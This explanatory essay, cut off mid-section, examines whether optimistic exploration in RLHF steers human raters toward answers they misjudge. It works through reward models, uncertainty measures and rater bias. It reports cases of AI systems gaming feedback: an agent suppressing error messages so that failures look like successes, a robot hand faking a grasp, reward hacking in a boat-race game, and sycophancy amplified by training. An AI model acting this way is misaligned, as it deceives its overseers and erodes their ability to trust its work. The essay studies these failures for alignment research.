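# Does optimistic exploration send human raters the outputs they judge worst?

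## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of its answers. The people choosing are called raters, and a prompt with two answers to compare is called a query. Collecting these choices is slow and expensive, so researchers have built methods to pick the queries that should be most useful for training. Many of these methods favor answers whose value the training system cannot yet predict. The question is whether raters also tend to misjudge those answers.

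*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) includes two model answers to a school problem. If a man had walked at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h, he would have covered 20 km more; how far did he actually walk? The shorter answer divides the extra 20 km by the extra 4 km/h, gets five hours, and correctly concludes that he walked 50 km. The longer one sets up two equations and solves them by substitution, but arrives at 33.33 km because one line has 3/5 where it should have 2/5. The answers come from two differently trained models, and the paper does not ask a rater to compare them. If a rater did compare them, one who checks the algebra will choose correctly, but one with forty comparisons left in the shift may judge by the layout and choose the wrong answer.

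A method could have a sound reason to pick this pair. If the system has few labels on anything similar, it has no basis for predicting whether raters will prefer the tidy derivation or the correct total, and one more label would help settle which they prefer. What the system learns then depends on which output the rater chooses.

### The training loop

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes online preference training as a series of rounds. In each round, the current language model (the "policy") samples two answers to a prompt, and a rater chooses one. The developers add this choice to the dataset and refit the reward model, which scores each answer, to all the choices collected so far. They then update the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, and use the updated policy to generate answers for the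 next round. Asghari and colleagues run this cycle on batches of 64 prompts.

Much preference training is offline instead. Developers collect raters' choices between a fixed model's outputs once and train on them afterwards, so nothing the reward model learns can affect what raters see. The worry about exploration arises only where training influences the next query.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into chances:

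P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. The formula has no term for correctness. If raters choose an answer 53 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is 0.12 in its favor, whether or not the answer is true.

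The update step needs a brake, since a model trained only to raise its score will drift toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the starting model:

maximize: average score − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the exact solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. They add that β is usually small, around 0.01 to 0.02 for OpenAI's InstructGPT. At β = 0.02, a score gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer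 over the other by about 400. Real training only approximates this solution, but the calculation shows why even a slight bias in the labels deserves attention.

### Doubt that labels can remove, and doubt that they cannot

Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more data would remove. Irreducible noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation in labels that remains however many are collected, for instance because raters have lasting differences in taste. Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several reward models from different random starting points and measuring how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such estimates, takes the mean of the scores as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

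Suppose the reward models forecast, on average, a 50% chance that the rater chooses A from a pair. If they all forecast 50%, the label is a coin toss, and collecting more labels won't change that. If half forecast 90% and the other half 10%, a handful of labels will show which half is wrong. The variance of the label is 0.25 in both cases. When the forecasts are unanimous, all of it is noise; when they are split, 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is noise.

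Some methods don't distinguish between the two. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that one popular rule measures noise. The rule ranks queries by the average entropy (unpredictability) of the predicted choice, so it selects the pairs on which the rater's answer should be most random, which are the hardest for a person to decide.

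Neither quantity measures whether raters are right. If the labels share a mistake, reward models trained on them will agree with one another, which counts as low uncertainty.

### Optimism, pessimism and leaving it to chance

Optimism means acting as if an uncertain answer were as good as the data allow. Its simplest form scores each answer at its mean plus a multiple of its uncertainty. Pessimism means acting as if the answer were as bad as the data allow, and scores it at the mean minus that multiple. Suppose a familiar answer has a mean score of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one has a mean of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With a multiple of two, the optimistic rule scores them 1.2 and 1.6 and selects the unfamiliar answer, while the pessimistic rule scores them 0.8 and −0.4 and selects the familiar one.

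Optimism is an old principle in the study of trial-and-error learning, appealing because it corrects itself. Either the untried answer turns out to be good, or feedback lowers its score and the method tries something else. This reasoning assumes that the feedback reflects the answer's real value. Developers use pessimism, by contrast, to keep a model away from answers with inflated scores and so limit reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the model does the intended task no better.

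In the training loop, optimism is usually an exploration bonus, a term that makes under-explored answers more likely. The algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) refits the reward model to the choices so far, adds the bonus to its scores, and then updates the language model. Other algorithms include the bonus when fitting the reward model. Chen and colleagues describe the result as an overestimate of uncertain rewards, which leads the language model toward answers with uncertain rewards.

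The alternative is passive exploration, which means sampling from the current model and relying on its randomness for variety. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the main approach of early online work. The weakness of this approach, according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), is that a model that gives the best answer a tiny probability may never produce it. With two samples per query, an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts would reach a rater about once in 5,000 queries on the same prompt, so in practice no rater would see it.

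### Optimism and the most informative pair

Optimism and the search for informative comparisons can select different queries, though many papers treat them as one idea. Optimism selects an answer that might be very good. A rule such as InfoMax selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, regardless of quality, so it can choose two answers that are probably mediocre. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares InfoMax with other rules.

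Li and Yan give an example in which the two aims diverge widely. It has three possible answers, one with a true reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. An existing optimistic algorithm has uncertain estimates of how the two bad answers compare with the good one, so its optimism makes the bad ones more likely. But it draws both answers in each query from the same updated model, so raters mostly compare the two bad answers with each other, and those labels don't reduce the uncertainty about how either compares with the good one. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least about 16%, the algorithm stays far from the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the reward range to β.

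Optimistic exploration is likely to select a long, confident, wrong answer whose score is high but uncertain, while a rule that ignores the score is not especially likely to select it. An experiment on informative pairs is therefore only indirect evidence about optimistic exploration, and vice versa.

### Random label error and rater bias

Raters make two kinds of error, which have opposite effects as labels accumulate. Random error favors neither answer systematically. If attentive raters choose the better answer 80% of the time but a quarter of all labels are coin tosses, the better answer still gets 72.5% of the labels on average, and collecting more labels makes its lead clearer. Consistent with this, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) stayed close to its uncorrupted baseline on two standard benchmarks when a quarter of its training labels were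 randomly corrupted.

Rater bias consistently shifts choices in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain style of answer. This raises the overall rate at which raters choose that style by 3 points, from 50% to 53%. The numbers are illustrative and the effect of stress on preference labels is a hypothesis, but the same arithmetic applies to any consistent bias. A sample of 100 labels is too small to distinguish 53% from an even split, but with 10,000 labels the difference is six standard errors, so the wrong conclusion would look certain.

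Training can then amplify this bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study raters who favor answers that agree with the user. They prove that under the KL-penalized objective, a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the reference model's answers. Their proof covers any measurable trait, so it would also apply to length or a confident tone if raters over-rewarded those.

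### Four steps that can fail separately

The claim that optimistic exploration does harm by showing raters what they judge worst needs all of the following to be true.

1. **The method really sends raters uncertain answers.** A bonus in the training objective does not guarantee this. In Li and Yan's example the algorithm registers the right uncertainty and still collects the wrong comparisons.

2. **Raters misjudge those answers more than others.** Two examples from Asghari and colleagues point in different directions. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the pair with the most disputed forecast was "positive" against "Neutral", while the least disputed pair gave the same verdict in different words. Here the uncertain query is the one with a real difference to judge. For a reading-comprehension question, the least disputed pair consisted of two nearly identical sentences, and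 the most disputed pair set two longer answers with different supporting arguments against each other. That takes more checking.

3. **The mistakes lean one way.** If hard queries merely make raters guess, the result is random label error, which wastes labels and slows learning without teaching the model a falsehood.

4. **Training on those labels leaves the model worse than passive exploration would.** Passive exploration is no refuge from rater bias, since the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe needs no exploration bonus. Exploration also brings good answers to light that passive sampling would miss. Harm means that the extra mistakes outweigh those finds.

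People often mistake evidence for one step for evidence for the whole. A study in which people believe persuasive wrong answers supports the second step, and perhaps the third, but it does not show whether an exploration method would have selected those answers.

### Why uncertain answers are the usual place to look

The opposing case is the textbook view. Active learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing what to label, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe its main idea as querying the points that most quickly reduce epistemic uncertainty. A reward model is most likely to be wrong where it has little training data, and a language model trained against it will sooner or later produce answers that the reward model overrates. Asking a rater about such answers early is the obvious way to catch an error that would otherwise remain.

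A good uncertainty measure doesn't have to produce hard questions, either. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Bıyık and co-workers on information gain, which scores a query by how much its answer would reveal. A confused rater's answer reveals little, so queries that people find easier score higher. In comparisons across the field, uncertainty-based selection often beats random selection, but sometimes the two perform about equally well.

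The largest reported gain comes from Asghari and colleagues. Their method sends the rater the pair of answers whose predicted preference varies most across 100 variants of a reward model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000. This is strong evidence that uncertain queries are informative about the rater, but it cannot show whether the rater was right. The same reward model, trained on human choices, was used to simulate the rater in training and to score the final evaluation, so learning its biases would have counted as success. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as answers grow more complex, and they suggest that AI systems help raters, for example by supplying a rationale to check.

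## A worked example with one persuasive answer and one biased rater

Two answers to one question can show when labeling an uncertain answer helps and when it does harm. The example and its round numbers are invented. The plain answer is correct, with a true value of 1. The persuasive answer is wrong, with a true value of 0, but it reads well, and a rater who doesn't check it may prefer it.

The reward model was trained on many labels for answers like the plain one, which it scores 0.8 ± 0.1, and few for answers like the persuasive one, which it scores 0.5 ± 0.8. The figure after the ± is the epistemic uncertainty. In this example, optimistic choice adds one times the uncertainty to the score, pessimistic choice subtracts the same amount, and greedy choice uses the score alone.

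| Rule | Plain answer | Persuasive answer | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.9 | 1.3 | persuasive |
| Greedy choice | 0.8 | 0.5 | plain |
| Pessimism | 0.7 | −0.3 | plain |

An optimistic method will therefore make the persuasive answer more likely, and a rater will soon have to compare it with the plain one. Whether passive exploration also leads to this comparison depends on the penalty β. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, then at β = 0.02 the score gap of 0.3 makes the plain answer about three million times as likely as the persuasive one, and raters will in practice never see the pair. At β = 0.2 the plain answer is only 4.5 times as likely, so about 30% of queries under passive exploration will compare the two answers, which is still less often than under the optimistic method.

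### What a hundred labels do

Suppose the rater has a bias of 1.5 toward the persuasive answer, so that it looks worth 1.5 when it is worth 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the apparent gap of 0.5 gives the persuasive answer a 62% chance of winning, compared with 27% if the rater were unbiased.

After 100 independent labels, the majority favors the wrong answer with about 99% probability. Comparisons measure only the gap between two scores, and the plain answer's score already had little uncertainty, so nearly all of the adjustment is to the persuasive answer's score. If the labels split 62 to 38, a standard Bayesian update moves that score from 0.5 ± 0.8 to about 1.2 ± 0.2. A pessimistic learner now compares 1.0 for the persuasive answer with 0.7 for the plain one, so it also picks the wrong answer. About 20 labels split in the same proportion are enough to change its choice.

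The high uncertainty that might have warned a developer at the start has gone.

The scores can also seem more reliable than they are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a region may make correlated judgments. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 labels from 1,000 raters carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. This correlation doesn't change the average bias, but a learner that treats every label as independent will become certain too early, whichever answer the labels favor.

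### The bias has to exceed the gap

The rater compares the plain answer's true value with the persuasive answer's true value plus the bias. Writing Δ for the true gap (here 1) and b for the bias, the formula becomes:

P(rater chooses the persuasive answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − Δ)))

The rater prefers the persuasive answer less than half the time when the bias b is smaller than the true gap in value Δ, and more than half the time when b is larger. As labels accumulate, the persuasive answer's lead in the fitted reward model approaches b − Δ. More labels therefore correct the model's ranking when b is smaller than Δ and reinforce its error when b is larger.

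With a bias of 0.5, the ranking is still correct. The persuasive answer now wins 38% of comparisons, and after 100 labels its score is about 0.3 ± 0.2. Even the optimistic rule prefers the plain answer, by 0.9 to 0.5. The bias still shrinks the fitted gap between the two answers, which tends toward 0.5 when it should be 1.

Random label errors narrow the apparent gap between the two answers, but they don't reverse the ranking unless more than half of the labels flip. If the rater is unbiased but 20% of the labels flip at random, the persuasive answer wins 36% of the time instead of 27% (0.8 × 27% plus 0.2 × 73%).

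The next table gives the persuasive answer's score after 100 labels that split exactly as expected. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.2, and the plain answer stays near 0.8 throughout. In the last column, the reward model starts out overrating the persuasive answer, at 1.1 ± 0.8.

| Rater | Persuasive answer wins | Score, starting from 0.5 | Score, starting from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 27% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
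| Unbiased, 20% of labels flipped | 36% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bias of 0.5 | 38% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Bias of 1.5 | 62% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The starting score hardly matters after 100 labels. What matters is the rater.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of the condition for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one. In the two-answer example, this average is b − Δ. When the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the fitted reward favors agreement on average if and only if the average log-odds are positive.

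Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine correcting answers 60% of the time, but beats a tenth only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are slightly negative because the one lopsided matchup outweighs the nine close ones. Raters can therefore favor the wrong kind of answer on most pairs without training the reward model to score it higher.

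To test how often rewards favor the wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which the user had added a mistaken belief. They generated 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers drew several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more answers increased agreement with the mistake on those prompts and reduced it on the others. These results are consistent with the gap exceeding the bias on most prompts but not on many others. They are only indirect evidence about raters, because a reward model can also score a false answer higher due to its own errors.

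### Labels cannot show which side of the line a pair is on

If the persuasive answer wins 62% of comparisons, the developer can explain the result in two ways. The answer may be worth 0 and the rater biased in its favor by 1.5, or the answer may be worth 1.5 and the rater unbiased. Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels won't show which is right.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) base a general proof on the same kind of ambiguity. They consider a learner whose observed reward may differ from the true one. For every possible world with true rewards between 0 and 1, they construct a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the learner observes exactly the same thing. The better a learner does in one world, the worse it does in the other. So if any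 corruption is possible, every learner's worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best achievable reward) is at least half that of the worst learner.

An error confined to a few situations can still be as large as the whole reward scale, so assuming that errors are small does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption natural but reject it because all of their motivating examples violate it. In one of them, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

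A threshold like the one in the example also appears in the theory of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes its payoff. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, study a learner that predicts payoffs from features of the options, using a model that is wrong by up to a fixed amount. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, learning is efficient only when that amount is below the smallest gap in payoff between the best option and any other, divided by the square root of the number of features. With 100 features, the tolerable error is about a tenth of the gap. The result is only a parallel, because the error is in the learner's model rather than in the feedback. But it suggests that a bias somewhat smaller than the gap may not be safe once a reward model has to generalize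 across many answers, as every real one does.

### The classic defense of optimism

The last column of the table gives the best argument for exploration. The reward model scores the persuasive answer at 1.1 and the plain one at 0.8, which is the wrong ranking, so greedy training on it without new labels will produce the wrong answer. Pessimism happens to avoid this mistake, scoring the persuasive answer at 0.3 and the plain one at 0.7, but it doesn't correct the reward model's inflated score. Optimism scores the persuasive answer at 1.9 and sends it to a rater. If the rater is unbiased, the score falls to about −0.1, which corrects the error in the reward model.

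Lattimore and Szepesvari (2017), in *Bandit Algorithms*, introduce the principle through a traveler choosing between the local cuisine and a familiar chain restaurant. An optimist assumes the local food could be amazing, tries it a few times, and then knows. Their standard algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each option a score equal to its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the number of tries grows:

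score = average payoff + √(2 log(1/δ) / number of tries)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the score falls below the option's true value. The algorithm always picks the option with the highest score. Each try of a bad option reduces its bonus and brings its average closer to the truth, so its score soon falls below the best option's. For payoffs with noise no wider than a standard normal distribution, Lattimore and Szepesvari prove that an option worse than the best by Δ gets at most 3 + 16 log(n)/Δ² tries on average in n rounds. With a gap of 1 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 150 tries.

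Lattimore and Szepesvari themselves state the premise that trying an option must give feedback about its worth. They warn that without this feedback, even sublinear regret may be unachievable, meaning that the average loss per round may not shrink toward zero however long the learner continues.

The rater with a bias of 1.5 breaks this premise. If UCB observes payoffs that average 1.5 for the persuasive answer and 1 for the plain one, the plain answer looks worse by 0.5. The theorem still holds for the observed payoffs, but it now limits how often UCB tries the plain answer, instead of limiting the persuasive answer to 150 tries. On average, the algorithm will try the plain answer at most about 590 times and pick the persuasive answer in the other 9,400 or so rounds, each of which loses a full unit of true value.

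### The noisy TV, an error of a different kind

Exploration can also go wrong without any bias, when a bonus rewards irreducible noise as if it were something the agent could learn. In the standard illustration, an agent receives a reward for reaching situations it predicts badly. If its environment contains a television that switches to a random channel at each press of a button, the agent may stay there pressing the button, since it can never predict the next picture.

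Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward for reaching the last room and a bonus for prediction error, and then added a TV and an action that changed the channel. The TV drastically slowed learning, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training. Burda and colleagues explain that the bonus doesn't fade because even a perfect model of a random event makes errors in predicting it, so the bonus settles at the event's entropy instead of zero.

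According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged with the first curiosity bonuses in 1991, as did the first remedy, rewarding the reduction of prediction error over time. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tests a recent version of this remedy on images of handwritten digits, where some transitions are predictable and others random. The bonus fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 steps, while an earlier noise-robust method took about 400 and favored the random transitions until then.

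Counting visits is only a partial remedy, because a bonus that shrinks with each visit shrinks at the same rate for learnable and unlearnable situations. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent with such a bonus spent 54.6% of its early training in the predictable part of the environment and only slightly more, 58.7%, of its late training there. It spent the rest of its time on noise.

Preference data is noisy. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that agreement among labelers is typically between 60% and 75%. It also found that choosing which pairs to label by epistemic uncertainty strongly outperformed choosing them by total uncertainty, which includes the noise.

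The persuasive answer wins 62% of the time, so a label on the pair has a variance of about 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. A bonus based on that variance would keep sending the pair to raters even after 10,000 labels. A bonus based on epistemic uncertainty would correctly stop, but by then the reward model would have learned the wrong ranking, and it would keep that ranking once the labels stopped.

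The remedies for the noisy TV therefore don't help with rater bias. A biased rater is predictable, and a reward model that learns the bias gets steadily better at predicting the rater's labels. A bonus for learning progress would reward this improvement as successful exploration.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far the bias has been a number added by hand. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how it can arise in a rater who reasons sensibly but does not see everything. In the paper's analysis, an agent acts over several steps with access to the full state of the environment, while the rater sees only an observation of it, such as a log file.

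The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and values each observation at the average true value of the events that could lie behind it. The rater then chooses between two observations by the Bradley-Terry rule applied to these apparent values. Standard training treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything. When each state always produces the same observation, training on unlimited comparisons recovers the apparent values exactly, up to a constant, and the policy that maximizes them is the one that looks best to the rater.

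In one of their examples, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. The rater reads the log. If the log contains nothing about the second installation, the agent may have skipped it, or may have tried, failed and hidden the failure. Suppose, with made-up values, that a skipped installation is worth 0 and a failed one −2. A rater who thinks there is a one in four chance of a hidden failure will value this log at −0.5. Suppressing the error then raises the apparent value of a failure by 1.5, which is the same bias that the persuasive answer had. If the rater were sure that such a log meant a hidden failure, suppressing the error would not raise the apparent value.

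Lang and colleagues define two errors for each course of events. The overestimation error is the apparent value minus the true value where that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is the reverse. They then compare the policy that training favors with a truly optimal one and define two failures:

- Deceptive inflation occurs when the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the optimal one and also looks better to the rater.
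- Overjustification occurs when the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the optimal one but a lower true value. The agent has paid too much to show that its work was good.

Their main theorem states that if a policy is best by apparent value but not by true value, it must show at least one of these failures relative to any truly optimal policy that is not also best by apparent value. The favored policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so the gap between its apparent value and its true value must be larger than the optimal policy's. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the favored policy must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. The other condition in each definition is already met because the favored policy looks better and is worse.

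A second example from Lang and colleagues shows overjustification. A successful installation produces no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log that the rater would rather not see. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent skipped the installation, detailed logging looks better than a silent success. Here the rater undervalues the good option, whereas with the persuasive answer the rater overvalued the bad one. The condition on bias and gap covers both cases if b is the difference between the rater's errors on the two options.

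In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, co-author Scott Emmons illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan with a child told to clean the house. The child can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation, or keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents notice, which is overjustification. Emmons also stressed that behavior can meet the definition of deception without intent or a model of the rater's mind, as long as trial and error selects it and it leaves the rater with a falsely high opinion.

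Lang and colleagues make mostly generous assumptions about the rater. They assume a single person with fixed values, who understands whatever is visible and makes no errors beyond the randomness in the Bradley-Terry rule. They acknowledge that people are not like this and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The exception is their assumption that the rater does not know which policy produced the observations. A perfect reasoner who knew this and understood the environment would value each policy correctly on average, and the discrepancy would disappear.

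Accounting for the rater's beliefs during training only partly helps. Lang and colleagues simulated the two installation tasks with two settings each, and standard training chose a suboptimal action in all four cases. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the optimal action in three cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The obstacle is the ambiguity that Everitt and colleagues exploit. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices between logs can't show how much the rater would mind the suppression.

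The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of everything the agent could do, which is more than any exploration method could deliver. Better exploration therefore cannot remove the problem while raters keep seeing the same partial view. The problem is also not specific to optimism, since passive exploration with enough variety would arrive at the same policy. Optimism can do extra harm only before the agent reaches that policy, by showing raters answers that they misjudge and that passive sampling would have reached later or not at all.

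## Experiments in which uncertainty chooses what raters compare

Measuring that extra harm would require experiments in which people answer the selected queries. In a 2017 experiment, contractors judged pairs of video clips chosen by a rule based on uncertainty. The largest experiments on language models use another model as the rater.

### Three reward models and a few hours of human labor

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using human choices instead of a score. Contractors read a short description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and took three to five seconds on average to choose between them. They could also mark two clips as equal or impossible to compare, and the researchers left the pairs marked impossible to compare out of the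 data.

To choose the pairs, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidates as they needed, had three reward models predict the winner of each, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They call this a crude approximation and report that in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

In that comparison, a program rather than people labeled every pair, using the true reward. It provided 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per game. The program never misjudged a clip, so rater error can't explain the poor results. Disagreement among three reward models was not always a good guide to which labels would help.

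All the runs with human raters used pairs chosen by disagreement, with one run per task. On the robot tasks, human labels were usually between half and fully as efficient as the program's labels. On most games, they did as well as the program's labels or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer program labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest human error, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of their work as possible explanations.

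In the game Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, although the program's labels eventually brought it close to an agent trained on the real score. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short Qbert clips are confusing to judge. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing that people struggle with the selected queries, but without a human run on random pairs, we can't tell whether the selection made things worse. In the driving game Enduro, by contrast, contractors favored any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the score, so a consistent bias in the labels can help.

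Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor chose at random when they fitted the reward models. This assumption allows for random label error but not for rater bias.

### The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

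The post also explains that the system requests feedback on the pairs it is most uncertain about, but OpenAI doesn't link that to the illusion. The episode is good evidence that a consistent error by raters can shape what an agent learns. It doesn't suggest that choosing uncertain clips caused the error, because any training that rewards apparent success could have taught the agent the same trick. The remedy doesn't suggest this either, since it changed what the evaluators could see, not which clips they compared.

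### Whether uncertain queries are hard to answer

The information-gain result that Kaufmann and colleagues cite comes from *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a study with human participants that compared two ways for a robot to learn what its user wants. The older way, volume removal, selects the query expected to rule out the most hypotheses about the user's preferences. If the user's preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 m/s, this rule can lead the robot to offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. The choice splits the possibilities in half, but no user can tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that asking the user to compare a clip with itself is an optimal query under volume removal.

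Their alternative subtracts the user's own doubt:

information gain = uncertainty about what the user will choose − the user's average uncertainty when choosing

In the earlier case, the reward models forecast a 50% chance on average. If they all forecast 50%, both terms equal one bit and the gain is zero. If half forecast 90% and half forecast 10%, the second term falls to 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits.

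Fifteen people tried both rules in simulations and twelve tried them on a real robot. Each answered 30 queries in random order, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each query. They rated the information-gain queries as easier in every setting. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those queries.

So queries selected by uncertainty do not have to be hard. But this evidence covers only one kind of difficulty. In the formula's model of the user, a choice is hard when the user values the two options almost equally. By that standard, choosing between a polished wrong answer and a plain correct one can be easy, if the rater picks the wrong answer quickly and confidently. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person. The participants also judged by their own tastes, so there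 was no separate fact for them to get wrong.

### Four ways to pick two answers out of a hundred

Choosing queries by disagreement did not immediately transfer to language models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), an ensemble of reward models did no better at choosing queries than random sampling. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its errors, perhaps because all its members started from the same pretrained model and were too similar.

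Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, got a much better result. They placed ten small reward models on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and kept them different by penalizing each for straying from its own random starting point. Nano wrote 100 candidate answers to each prompt, from which an active rule chose two. They compared four rules:

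- Passive exploration takes two samples from the language model and ignores the reward models.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and draws two candidates with chances proportional to exp(score/temperature). Low temperatures worked best, which means that it nearly always chose high-scoring answers.
- Infomax has every reward model forecast the rater's choice for every pair, and selects the pair whose forecasts have the greatest variance.
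- Double Thompson sampling picks a reward model at random and takes its highest-scoring candidate, then does the same with a second random pick. If both picks give the same candidate, it repeats the second step up to 30 times before taking a random candidate.

An invented case with five answers and three reward models shows how differently the active rules behave.

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | Average |
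|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| E | −3.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

Boltzmann exploration on the average scores, at a temperature of 0.1, almost always compares A with B. Infomax compares D with E, because the three reward models give D a 95%, 5% and 50% chance of beating E. Double Thompson sampling compares A with C, the only answers that any reward model ranks first.

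Dwaracherla and colleagues measured success by how often the simulated rater preferred the system's answer to one from plain Nano. The system produced each answer by generating 100 candidates and returning the one its reward model scored highest. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to reach the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues think this is probably because infomax selects comparisons for the information they provide, whether or not that information helps to find good answers. For example, comparing D with E resolves real uncertainty, but every reward model already ranks both below A, so the system would never return either.

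Double Thompson sampling is the closest of the four rules to optimism, because it can select an uncertain answer if any plausible reward model ranks that answer first. Suppose the scores of the plain and persuasive answers in the worked example are independent and normally distributed. A random draw then ranks the persuasive answer first about 35% of the time before any labels, and about 96% of the time after 100 labels from the rater with a bias of 1.5.

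The study also traces a single prompt on which using uncertainty helped. The simulated rater preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 queries, double Thompson sampling had learned the right ranking and Boltzmann exploration had not. The double Thompson forecast had dipped below 50% at times, but its range of uncertainty always reached above 50%, so it did not rule out the right ranking before later labels corrected the forecast. This illustrates the classic defense of optimism. However, "right" here means only what the simulated rater prefers. If that preference had come from a bias toward a polished falsehood, the same learning curve would still have counted as a success.

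### Sixteen candidates and a hundred reward models

Asghari and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers from the 2024 study, use infomax in a full training loop. The 2024 study left the language model unchanged. In the new one, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters writes 16 candidates for each prompt, and infomax selects two of them using the predictions of 100 small reward models. Because the Gemma model keeps improving, infomax may waste fewer labels here on answers like D and E.

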